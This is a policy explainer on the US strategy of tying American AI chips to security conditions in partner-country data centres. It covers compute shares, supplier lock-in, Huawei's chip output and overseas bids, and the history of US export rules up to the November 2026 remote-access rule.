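# Building US AI Technology and Security Requirements into Allied Data Centres

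## What does it mean to build US technology and security into overseas data centres?

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. These computers depend on processors designed for the work, called AI chips, and the leading chips come from US companies such as Nvidia. Most of the largest data centres are in the United States, but many other countries now want their own. Since 2025, the US government has been trying to settle early what technology those data centres will run on and who may use them.

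The US offers the host country, where the data centre is located, US-origin technology. This means chips, software, cloud services and AI models that US companies make or design, or that fall under US export law. It includes Nvidia-designed chips made in Taiwan. In exchange, the data centre's owners and operators accept US security requirements, for example that the chips stay at the agreed address and that nobody rents them to a barred customer. US officials hope to conclude such agreements before Chinese suppliers establish themselves.

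A data centre could use American chips without having to meet any security requirements, and one full of Chinese chips could be very secure. The strategy links US technology to security by supplying American chips only to data centres that meet security requirements.

President Trump put the commercial half into an executive order in 2025. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* that the order promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications in a single offer. The packages are intended for "allies and partners worldwide", partly to reduce reliance on systems from adversarial nations. The Commerce Department runs the resulting American AI Exports Program.

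### What an AI data centre contains

The chips that do the computing in an AI data centre work in large groups. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes how operators pack the chips close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then release the heat. A big site is hard to hide because its chillers are easy to spot on satellite images.

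Data centres get electricity from the grid, from on-site gas turbines, or from both, usually with diesel generators in reserve. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. That is one reason analysts measure compute, the processing capacity available for AI work, in more than one way. Some count megawatts, while others count chips, often converted into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. US export rules use a measure of a chip's computing power called total processing performance, or TPP.

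The supply of electricity largely determines where companies build data centres. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about 5% of US generation but around 90% of Britain's. Distance from users matters far less. A signal takes roughly 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Customers can therefore use chips in another country over a network, which is known as remote access, and hardly notice the delay.

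A site's security also depends on the people who work there. Construction can involve thousands of workers from many firms, and vetting them all is hard. Once the machines are running, technicians, network engineers and guards work at the site.

The most valuable thing in a data centre may be a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, a large group of chips produces the weights by processing vast amounts of data for weeks or months and adjusting the numbers along the way. The compute used to train the most advanced, or "frontier", models grows about fivefold a year. Running a model, called inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. A single request needs far fewer chips than training, and an operator can spread the work over many sites. But the chips that answer requests need the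 weights in memory, so a thief could steal a model even from a data centre that has never trained one.

### Owner, operator, customer and host government

Four parties may be involved in one data centre. The owner holds title to the chips. The operator runs the machines and decides who gets an account. The customer rents compute and chooses what to do with it, and the host government sets the laws that apply to the site. One company can fill several of these roles, but often does not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the world's AI chips, and most frontier developers do not own the ones they use.

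A company's headquarters and its machines can also be in different countries. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) linked Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity in Switzerland to only one. Vietnamese companies held one position, while activity in Vietnam accounted for four. Liu and Turobov note that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activity is enough to establish government control.

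Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre has US chips, an owner from the host country, a US cloud company as operator and a drug maker from a third country as its main customer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and just over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that ratio, the hypothetical site would hold roughly 50,000 chips. In the paper's financial model, a US site of this size is worth about $10 billion over its life.

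| Party | What it controls | What it can promise | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (local company) | The chips themselves | To keep them on site, not resell them, and let inspectors count them | Conditions in the US export licence |
| Operator (US cloud company) | Accounts, software, staff access | To check who customers are, keep logs and protect model weights | US law, plus any licence conditions |
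| Customer (foreign drug maker) | The work it runs | To state its identity and purpose, and not sublet its access | Its contract with the operator |
| Host government | Customs, police, courts | To prosecute smugglers and admit US inspectors | An agreement with the US government |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues the export licence. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a "validated end user" (VEU), who can then receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. Both tools work best against diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer, place or use that BIS did not authorise.

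The customer is the hardest of the four for US rules to reach. A firm that could never buy the chips might rent them, and a rule that covers only shipments will miss this because the chips don't move. The operator's nationality matters so much because, if a local company replaces the US cloud company, no company based in the United States sees who logs in. BIS would then have to write customer checks into the owner's licence and rely on a foreign firm to carry them out.

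The host government also has leverage over the operator. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it can tax the operator, require local partners and insist that certain data stay in the country, and that it can bargain more easily once the company has committed capital there.

### The argument for moving early

The strategy rests on four claims, each of which depends on the one before. The United States holds most of the supply of AI compute. Partner countries want some of it now. Because they want it now, they will accept security conditions as part of the deal. What they build now will influence what they buy for years.

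The claim about supply has strong support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The weak spot is manufacturing. US companies design and sell the chips, and US law applies to them, but most of the manufacturing happens abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind leading models.

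Announced projects also show clear demand, though developers may never finish some of them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, lists gigawatt-scale projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Developers are in a hurry because a long time to power, the wait between a data centre's approval and its chips running, is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US site about $550 million in lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A developer facing losses like that has good reason to sign with whoever can deliver chips soonest.

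The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the buildout. It argues that this shortage gives the United States more leverage over buyers and more reason to be selective about them, because a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is unavailable in Texas (CNAS 2026).

The third claim, about conditions, is the weakest of the four so far. *Global Compute and National Security* (CNAS, 2025) supports it, arguing that the United States should "promote" its technology abroad as well as protect it. Under its proposal, frontier training would stay in the United States and its closest allies, partners elsewhere would get less compute, and safeguards would keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States. But when CNAS published the paper in July 2025, the US and UAE governments had already announced a five-gigawatt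 campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with the security measures still under development. Settling those measures before the announcement would have made better use of US leverage.

Economists use the term "lock-in" for cases where switching suppliers costs so much that buyers stay with their first choice. CNAS expects US leadership in supplying compute to "crowd out" Chinese influence in this way.

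### Which countries count as allies

Official language pairs "allies" with "partners", and not all the countries involved are treaty allies. CNAS named six priority countries: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom. Australia and Britain are treaty allies and share defence technology with the United States through the AUKUS partnership. The UAE, which plans the largest single campus on the Europe 2031 list, is not a treaty ally. "Partner country" is the safer term for any state that cooperates with the United States on AI, with or without a defence treaty.

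Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead want a loose coalition of democracies, including India, and warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf monarchies. They see some of the same thinking in Pax Silica, the Trump administration's initiative to secure the AI supply chain with other governments, but suspect the administration is looking mainly to the Gulf for data centres.

### Where the compute is now

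The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute on its soil, though the exact share depends on the date and the measure. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the US had about three-quarters of the performance of known chip clusters and China had 15%. Estimates of this kind relied on limited data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the dataset, covered only 10–20% of world performance. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate based on customs records, which track the chips themselves. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch figure cited in the Taiwanese news report 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

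| Measure | Date | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | – | Epoch AI |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | – | Epoch AI |
| Newly acquired compute | First half of 2026 | 78% | – | – | 何 |
| Capacity by power draw | 2026 | – | about 11% | about 5% | Europe 2031 |
| Capacity by chip performance | 2026 | – | about 5% | – | Europe 2031 |

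China's share varies most with the choice of measure. It is about 18% by chip count, but Chinese chips are slower and less energy-efficient. Secrecy and smuggling also make the total uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

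The gap is wider among the largest data centres. Of the roughly 60 largest sites finished or under construction in July 2026, three were in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

Most US allies have very little AI computing power. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI clusters in operation. This could change, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chips delivered over the next two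 years could provide more computing power than everything installed so far.

### The main objections

Critics doubt that officials in Washington can tell whether the owner or operator of an overseas data centre is keeping its promises. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the danger that these sites could be attacked, and Iran struck two Amazon sites in the UAE in March 2026. Some Gulf governments have close ties to Beijing and an interest in using AI for surveillance, so the United States could strengthen states that do not share its aims. Host countries risk a dependence on American suppliers that a later US administration could exploit, and even close allies have called for compute that is not American. If Huawei makes so few chips, China may have little to export for now, which weakens the case for acting quickly. Operators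 also replace their chips every three to six years, so a country that buys American in 2026 will face the same choice again by about 2032.

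## Does arriving first keep competitors out?

The hurry in the US strategy makes sense only if a country's first purchase of chips strongly affects its next one, three to six years later. If changing supplier is expensive, a Chinese company that enters the market late will find few buyers. Otherwise, the United States gets a few years of sales and influence and then has to compete again, perhaps against a stronger Huawei.

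Lock-in is a matter of degree. If a rival's product is worth b dollars more a year than the current supplier's over n years of use, and switching costs S dollars once, the buyer switches when n × b is greater than S. Arriving first raises S but doesn't hold down b, which grows whenever the rival's chips get better or cheaper.

S also shrinks as the chips age. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on chips that last five years. If it changes supplier after two years, it loses three-fifths of their working life, or $1.2 billion if their value falls evenly. After five years it loses nothing on the chips, because it has to buy new ones anyway. S is then only the cost of converting software, retraining staff and altering the building.

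### Which layers are costly to switch

The table gives rough judgements for a large customer such as a ministry or a bank.

| Layer | What a switch involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Connecting the software to another model, then testing and adjusting it | Low |
| Applications | Moving records, rebuilding links to other systems, repeating security approvals | Often high |
| Cloud contract | Waiting out the term or paying for unused capacity, then moving data and programs | High during the term, moderate at its end |
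| Chips and programming tools | Buying new chips and converting code written for the old ones | High in mid-life, moderate at replacement |
| Staff skills | Retraining engineers or hiring new ones | Moderate |
| Building | Refitting racks, coolant pipes and network cables | Moderate, and lowest when the chips are due for replacement |

Models are the easiest layer to change. CNAS, which argues for moving early in a July 2025 report, accepts that customers can replace most software and models relatively easily. They still have to test the replacement, and a customer that has trained a model further on its own data must repeat that training on the new one.

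Much of the difficulty of switching to another company's chips comes from software. Nvidia released its programming platform, CUDA, in 2007, and a great deal of AI code is written for it. Huawei's chips need different tools. Most developers, however, work in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run the same program on several kinds of chip. Switching is difficult mainly for code that engineers have tuned by hand for speed, and for very large training runs, where a fault in unfamiliar software can stop thousands of chips at once.

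Companies manage without Nvidia when they have a reason to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon, which both design their own AI chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that by October 2025 capable models in China had begun to run on chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, and that developers had trained some models on Chinese chips. But US export rules had left Chinese companies little choice. A ministry in a partner country would probably put up with much more before it switched suppliers.

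The building lasts longest, and CNAS relies heavily on this. It argues that today's decisions will shape the AI ecosystem "for decades", because few countries or companies will want to replace whole data centres. But most of the parts that last for decades, such as the land, the grid connection and the shell, could be used with any supplier's equipment. The racks, the coolant plumbing next to the chips and the high-speed network between them are designed around one supplier. An operator has to rework much of this for each new generation of chips, even when it stays with Nvidia.

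Limited electricity is a stronger reason for a host country to keep Nvidia chips. A site can draw only as much power as its grid connection allows, and Europe 2031's figures imply that Chinese data centres get less than half the world average of computing out of each megawatt. A country that replaced Nvidia chips with Huawei's would lose much of its compute unless it also found more power. But this advantage comes from the chips' efficiency, and Nvidia would have it even if Huawei had arrived first.

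US ownership of a data centre may keep competitors out more effectively than US technology does. A US hyperscaler that owns and runs the site also chooses its next chips, whereas a local owner can reconsider its supplier at every replacement. An early agreement that puts a US company in charge should therefore last longer than one that only covers chip sales.

### What happened with Huawei's 5G equipment

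CNAS draws its main warning from mobile phone networks. Huawei took a lead in 5G equipment before the United States and its allies recognised the security risk. By then, phone companies in many countries, including the United States and Britain, had installed Huawei's products. Technical analysts concluded that nobody can fully protect a 5G network from the company that supplies it, because the supplier keeps privileged access.

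Removing the equipment was slow and costly. BT, the leading British telecoms company, estimated the cost at about $646 million over five years. In the United States, rural phone companies were still taking out Chinese equipment in late 2024, when Congress authorised another $3 billion to help them.

The first Trump administration also ran a diplomatic campaign, the Clean Network initiative, which urged governments and phone companies to keep Chinese suppliers out. CNAS notes that Huawei still makes up 30% of telecoms equipment worldwide. That figure includes China, where the campaign could have had no effect, so it is a poor measure of the campaign's effect elsewhere. In Britain, at least, US restrictions on Huawei's chip supply seem to have mattered more than diplomacy. The government ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks in July 2020, two months after new US rules cut the company off from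 chips made with American technology. Ministers cited the effect of those rules as their reason.

So installed equipment is hard to remove, but a rich country can do it. BT's total bill was only slightly more than Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt US data centre.

Data centres also differ from phone networks in ways that weaken the comparison. A national network has thousands of masts, and early 5G equipment had to work with the 4G equipment already on them, which favoured the existing supplier. An AI data centre stands on one site, and its operator can put another supplier's chips in the next hall. The biggest difference is that Huawei could deliver 5G equipment in large quantities at low prices but cannot do the same with AI chips. Nvidia now holds the position in AI chips that Huawei once held in 5G.

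The security worry carries over better. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence services on request, and a government that ran its systems in a Huawei-built data centre might never detect that Huawei had kept access to them. This risk explains why US officials want to keep Huawei out, but it doesn't show that they have to hurry.

### How many chips China can spare

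Different methods give similar estimates of the scale of Huawei's output. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with the foreign memory it has stockpiled or smuggled. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

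*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, deliberately used assumptions generous to Huawei. It assumed the company would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

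In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the US Senate that, by one estimate, Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a leading Nvidia chip, in 2026. US production would be about 6.9 million. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 50,000 of these chips, so Huawei's entire output for the year would fill between one and three such sites. Even the high estimate is less than a third of the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year planned for the UAE alone.

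Chinese customers want those chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the production figures that Feith cited, expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand, so any chips Huawei exports would leave fewer for Chinese companies.

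The shortage will probably ease. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow through 2030, after which Huawei will be limited more by its chips' weaker performance than by how many it can make. Epoch AI expects those chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years throughout. Huawei also keeps releasing new chips. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the Ascend 960 is due for commercial release in 2027. Chips that partner countries install in 2026 will come up for replacement from 2029, when Huawei should have more to sell. The advantage of selling early will last only if lock-in keeps those countries buying US chips at that point, which is still untested.

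US policy towards China also affects the size of the gap. IFP estimated that the United States would make 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China in 2026, but only if no American chips reached China by sale or smuggling. Feith warned that selling more chips to China could help Chinese companies build stronger cloud services and export AI infrastructure to other countries. The administration could therefore rush to enter foreign markets before Chinese suppliers while its chip sales made those suppliers more competitive.

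### What Huawei has sold abroad

Huawei's efforts to export its Ascend AI chips have attracted far more attention than their results justify. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that a national programme would adapt models such as DeepSeek's for local use and run them on Ascend chips. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the speech the next day as evidence that the US needed to act quickly and repeal the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. The minister's office later withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

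*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes an offer Huawei had made to Egypt by August 2026. Huawei proposed to supply 1,408 of its top-end Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 more chips for two inference clusters, and to finish the build in 12 months. The chips would together provide about as much computing power as a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers without completing a sale. In 2025 it had offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but only its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the best one.

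Huawei bid first in Egypt, but Egypt chose American chips for the larger project. The US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo in September. According to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026), Egypt met a US consortium after Xi left and soon announced its first large AI data centre, a 200-megawatt, $1 billion site with Nvidia technology.

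The size of that win is uncertain. A 200-megawatt site can run roughly 100,000 chips, but $1 billion would cover only $10,000 per chip, including the building. Leading Nvidia chips cost far more, so the first phase is probably much smaller. It may also be the project that Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* describes as Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre with Nvidia chips. None of those three companies is American, so if the two projects are the same, ordinary commercial demand may have mattered as much as diplomacy. An Nvidia site also doesn't stop Egypt from buying Huawei's system.

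Malaysia's government considered Huawei for a system of its own even though the country already had data centres with American chips, some of which Chinese firms have used. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million project to gain more control over national data (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reports that the chips under consideration were Huawei's Ascend 910C. As of 8 September, Malaysia had not announced a supplier or the number of chips.

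In June 2026 Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America said the company was also considering Ascend chips for that region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). On 30 November Huawei Cloud began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting suits a company with few chips, because the same machines can serve customers in several countries and nobody has to build a data centre first. But it gives Huawei a weaker hold on customers, who have bought no hardware and can leave when their contracts end.

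China can't supply a Gulf-scale campus, but small volumes can still matter because they could equip a good number of ministries. Feith told the Senate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, the Egyptian order equals about 250 to 400 top Nvidia chips. If Beijing told Huawei to set aside 5% of its 2026 output for export, that would equal 3,100 to 8,000 top Nvidia chips on the estimates Feith cited, enough for 8 to 32 systems of the Egyptian size.

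### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese AI models can spread without Chinese hardware. Chinese companies have released many capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. The Malaysian programme of 2025 would have run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a ministry could run the same models in an American-equipped data centre.

This weakens one part of the CNAS case. CNAS warns that countries which rely on Chinese AI could import Chinese censorship, and cites evidence of it in DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025. That danger comes from the model, so American chips don't protect against it unless the operator or the contract restricts which models customers may run. Partly for this reason, the full-stack packages that the White House promotes include American models, but a customer can replace those as easily as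 any other model.

China has begun to set terms for its own exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access over the internet or technology already public through open-source releases, so existing open-weight models would keep circulating. But a government that wanted a complete Chinese system might need Beijing's permission, much as buyers of Nvidia chips may need Washington's.

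China is also courting governments through diplomacy. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. It could help Chinese companies meet officials and influence technical standards, but it would not increase Huawei's supply of chips.

### Move now, or wait for stricter terms?

CNAS's strongest evidence for moving early is the Digital Silk Road, China's programme since 2015 of building data centres, cables and phone networks abroad. Many governments accepted technology that CNAS considers inferior, along with its risks, because the alternatives were too expensive or too complicated to obtain. On this view, slow American licensing helps Huawei. CNAS adds that the US should use its lead while it has one, since the lead may not last: China is spending close to $100 billion through a state fund to build up its chip industry.

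CNAS's examples of Chinese coercion are less convincing. After the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize went to a Chinese dissident, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, and Norway's share of the Chinese salmon market fell from about 90% to less than 30% in three years. In 2020 China banned Australian rock lobster. In both cases China used its power as a customer, so a country can avoid Huawei entirely and still be just as exposed to this kind of pressure.

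The case for waiting starts from the same chip shortage. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a disagreement inside the Trump administration in July 2025. Some officials feared that Huawei would lock in customers with small shipments and send larger ones later. Others worried that large exports of American chips could benefit Beijing, and argued that Nvidia's dominance gave the United States the leverage to demand stronger security at overseas data centres. Feith's figures on the shortage support the premise of the case for waiting, but he does not draw its conclusion. He wants tighter controls on China and faster exports to trusted partners.

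Whether a delay loses the sale to a competitor depends largely on the size of the buyer. A developer that wants a gigawatt of AI chips in 2026 can't get them from Huawei or any other non-US supplier, so US negotiators can hold out for inspections and customer checks before they approve anything. A ministry that wants the compute of a few hundred Nvidia chips does have an alternative, and a year's delay could lose the sale. Yet US officials have hurried most over the largest projects, including the Gulf campuses announced before their security terms were settled.

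Supporters of moving early still have to show that a first sale keeps buyers on American chips. This can be tested from about 2029, when local owners of American chips will be able to choose between a new American generation and chips that Huawei can actually deliver. If they stay with American chips only because those are better, arriving first will have added little. Supporters also have to show that moving quickly doesn't mean giving up the security conditions that are supposed to come with the chips.

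Advocates of waiting have to show that delay produces better terms, since a stalled licence can just as easily produce nothing. Their argument also requires Chinese memory production to stay low, which depends partly on whether the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that US controls on this equipment remained loose and that Japanese and Dutch suppliers were still selling it to China.

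## Which US export rules decide who can build with American chips?

US officials can attach security conditions to a chip sale only if the buyer needs their permission. BIS's Export Administration Regulations determine who needs it, and they have changed several times since 2022. BIS first required licences for a list of countries. In January 2025 it announced a worldwide system of tiers and quotas, which the Trump administration dropped four months later in favour of separate deals. In November 2026 BIS returned to general rules and, for the first time, made the licence depend on who rents the chips as well as who buys them.

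### How US law reaches a chip abroad

BIS has controlled AI chips by their performance since October 2022. The first version covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for China. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on TPP. The formula is:

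TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so the result is the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score. The strictest controls start at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's score.

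Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if they are made in a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chip designers rely on American design software and the leading foundries use American machines, so the rule covers almost any advanced AI chip, including one designed by a foreign company. BIS expanded the rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component Huawei is short of. The chips stay under US law after the first sale, so an owner in Malaysia who wants to resell them to a buyer in Thailand has to check the US rules again.

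Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on where it is headquartered as well as where it is located. According to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, since November 2023 BIS has required a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence even if the chips never leave Singapore.

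Where the rules require a licence, the seller normally applies for it, and BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. Under the regulations, officials start from approval, start from refusal (a "presumption of denial") or decide case by case, depending on the kind of application. Breaking a licence condition violates US export law. Fines are hard to collect from a foreign owner with no assets in the United States, so the threat of getting no more chips is probably a stronger deterrent.

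In October 2024 BIS opened validated end user status to data centres through *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Officials vet a company once, checking its customers and security, and the company must accept visits by US inspectors. BIS presented the status as a quick and reliable way for trusted buyers to get chips. The status also gives buyers a reason to invest in security before the chips arrive, because it makes every later delivery easier.

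### Tiers and caps: the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a much larger scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with specified exemptions. It also introduced the first US export control on model weights. This covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained using more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

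The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries and Macau could buy almost none. The middle tier held all other countries, including India, Israel, Brazil, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

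Small orders did not count towards that cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies that wanted far more could apply for one of the two types of validated end user status that *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. A "universal" validated end user, from the United States or a close ally, could build data centres around the world on one authorisation. It had to keep at least 75% of its compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any other country. A "national" validated end user could come from any country not under an arms embargo and build at specified locations, with up to about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027.

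Both kinds had to meet US security standards. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), these were to take effect in January 2026. The requirement was the most direct attempt so far to build security into foreign data centres by law. An Indian company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed would have known what it had to do, and BIS would not have had to negotiate with India.

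But the rule gave many friendly countries worse terms than the closest allies. Poland, a NATO member, had a cap and Germany did not, although the two share a single market. The caps were also small compared with some governments' plans. The UAE later planned for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each chip were no more powerful than an H100, that would have used up the country's three-year allocation in about five weeks, unless companies with validated end user status had imported most of them. Industry, partners and allies all protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

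### Eighteen months of separate deals

BIS promised a replacement, but none appeared until November 2026. In the meantime the administration negotiated with governments one at a time, most prominently in the Gulf, where the older rules still required licences that it could offer to grant.

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied. For example, it had moved the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buying the most powerful chips into a part of the regulations that BIS later said it would not enforce. BIS had to issue guidance in 2026 to confirm that these buyers still needed a licence.

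President Trump also announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China itself in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the policy into a regulation five weeks later, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now decide case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which they previously refused by default. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it falls well within the TPP limit.

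That fit poorly with the effort to keep Chinese users away from American chips in foreign data centres. So did the fact that Chinese companies could rent those chips without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a rack of H100s, but could legally rent a thousand H100s from a Malaysian data centre without one.

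### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS moved to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", the federal government's name for all AI since September, whatever its ability. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS issued the 132-page rule without the usual notice and comment. It is an "interim final rule", so it already applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

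#### Renting to Chinese companies

The main change is that exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" compute (more than 12 million TPP) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

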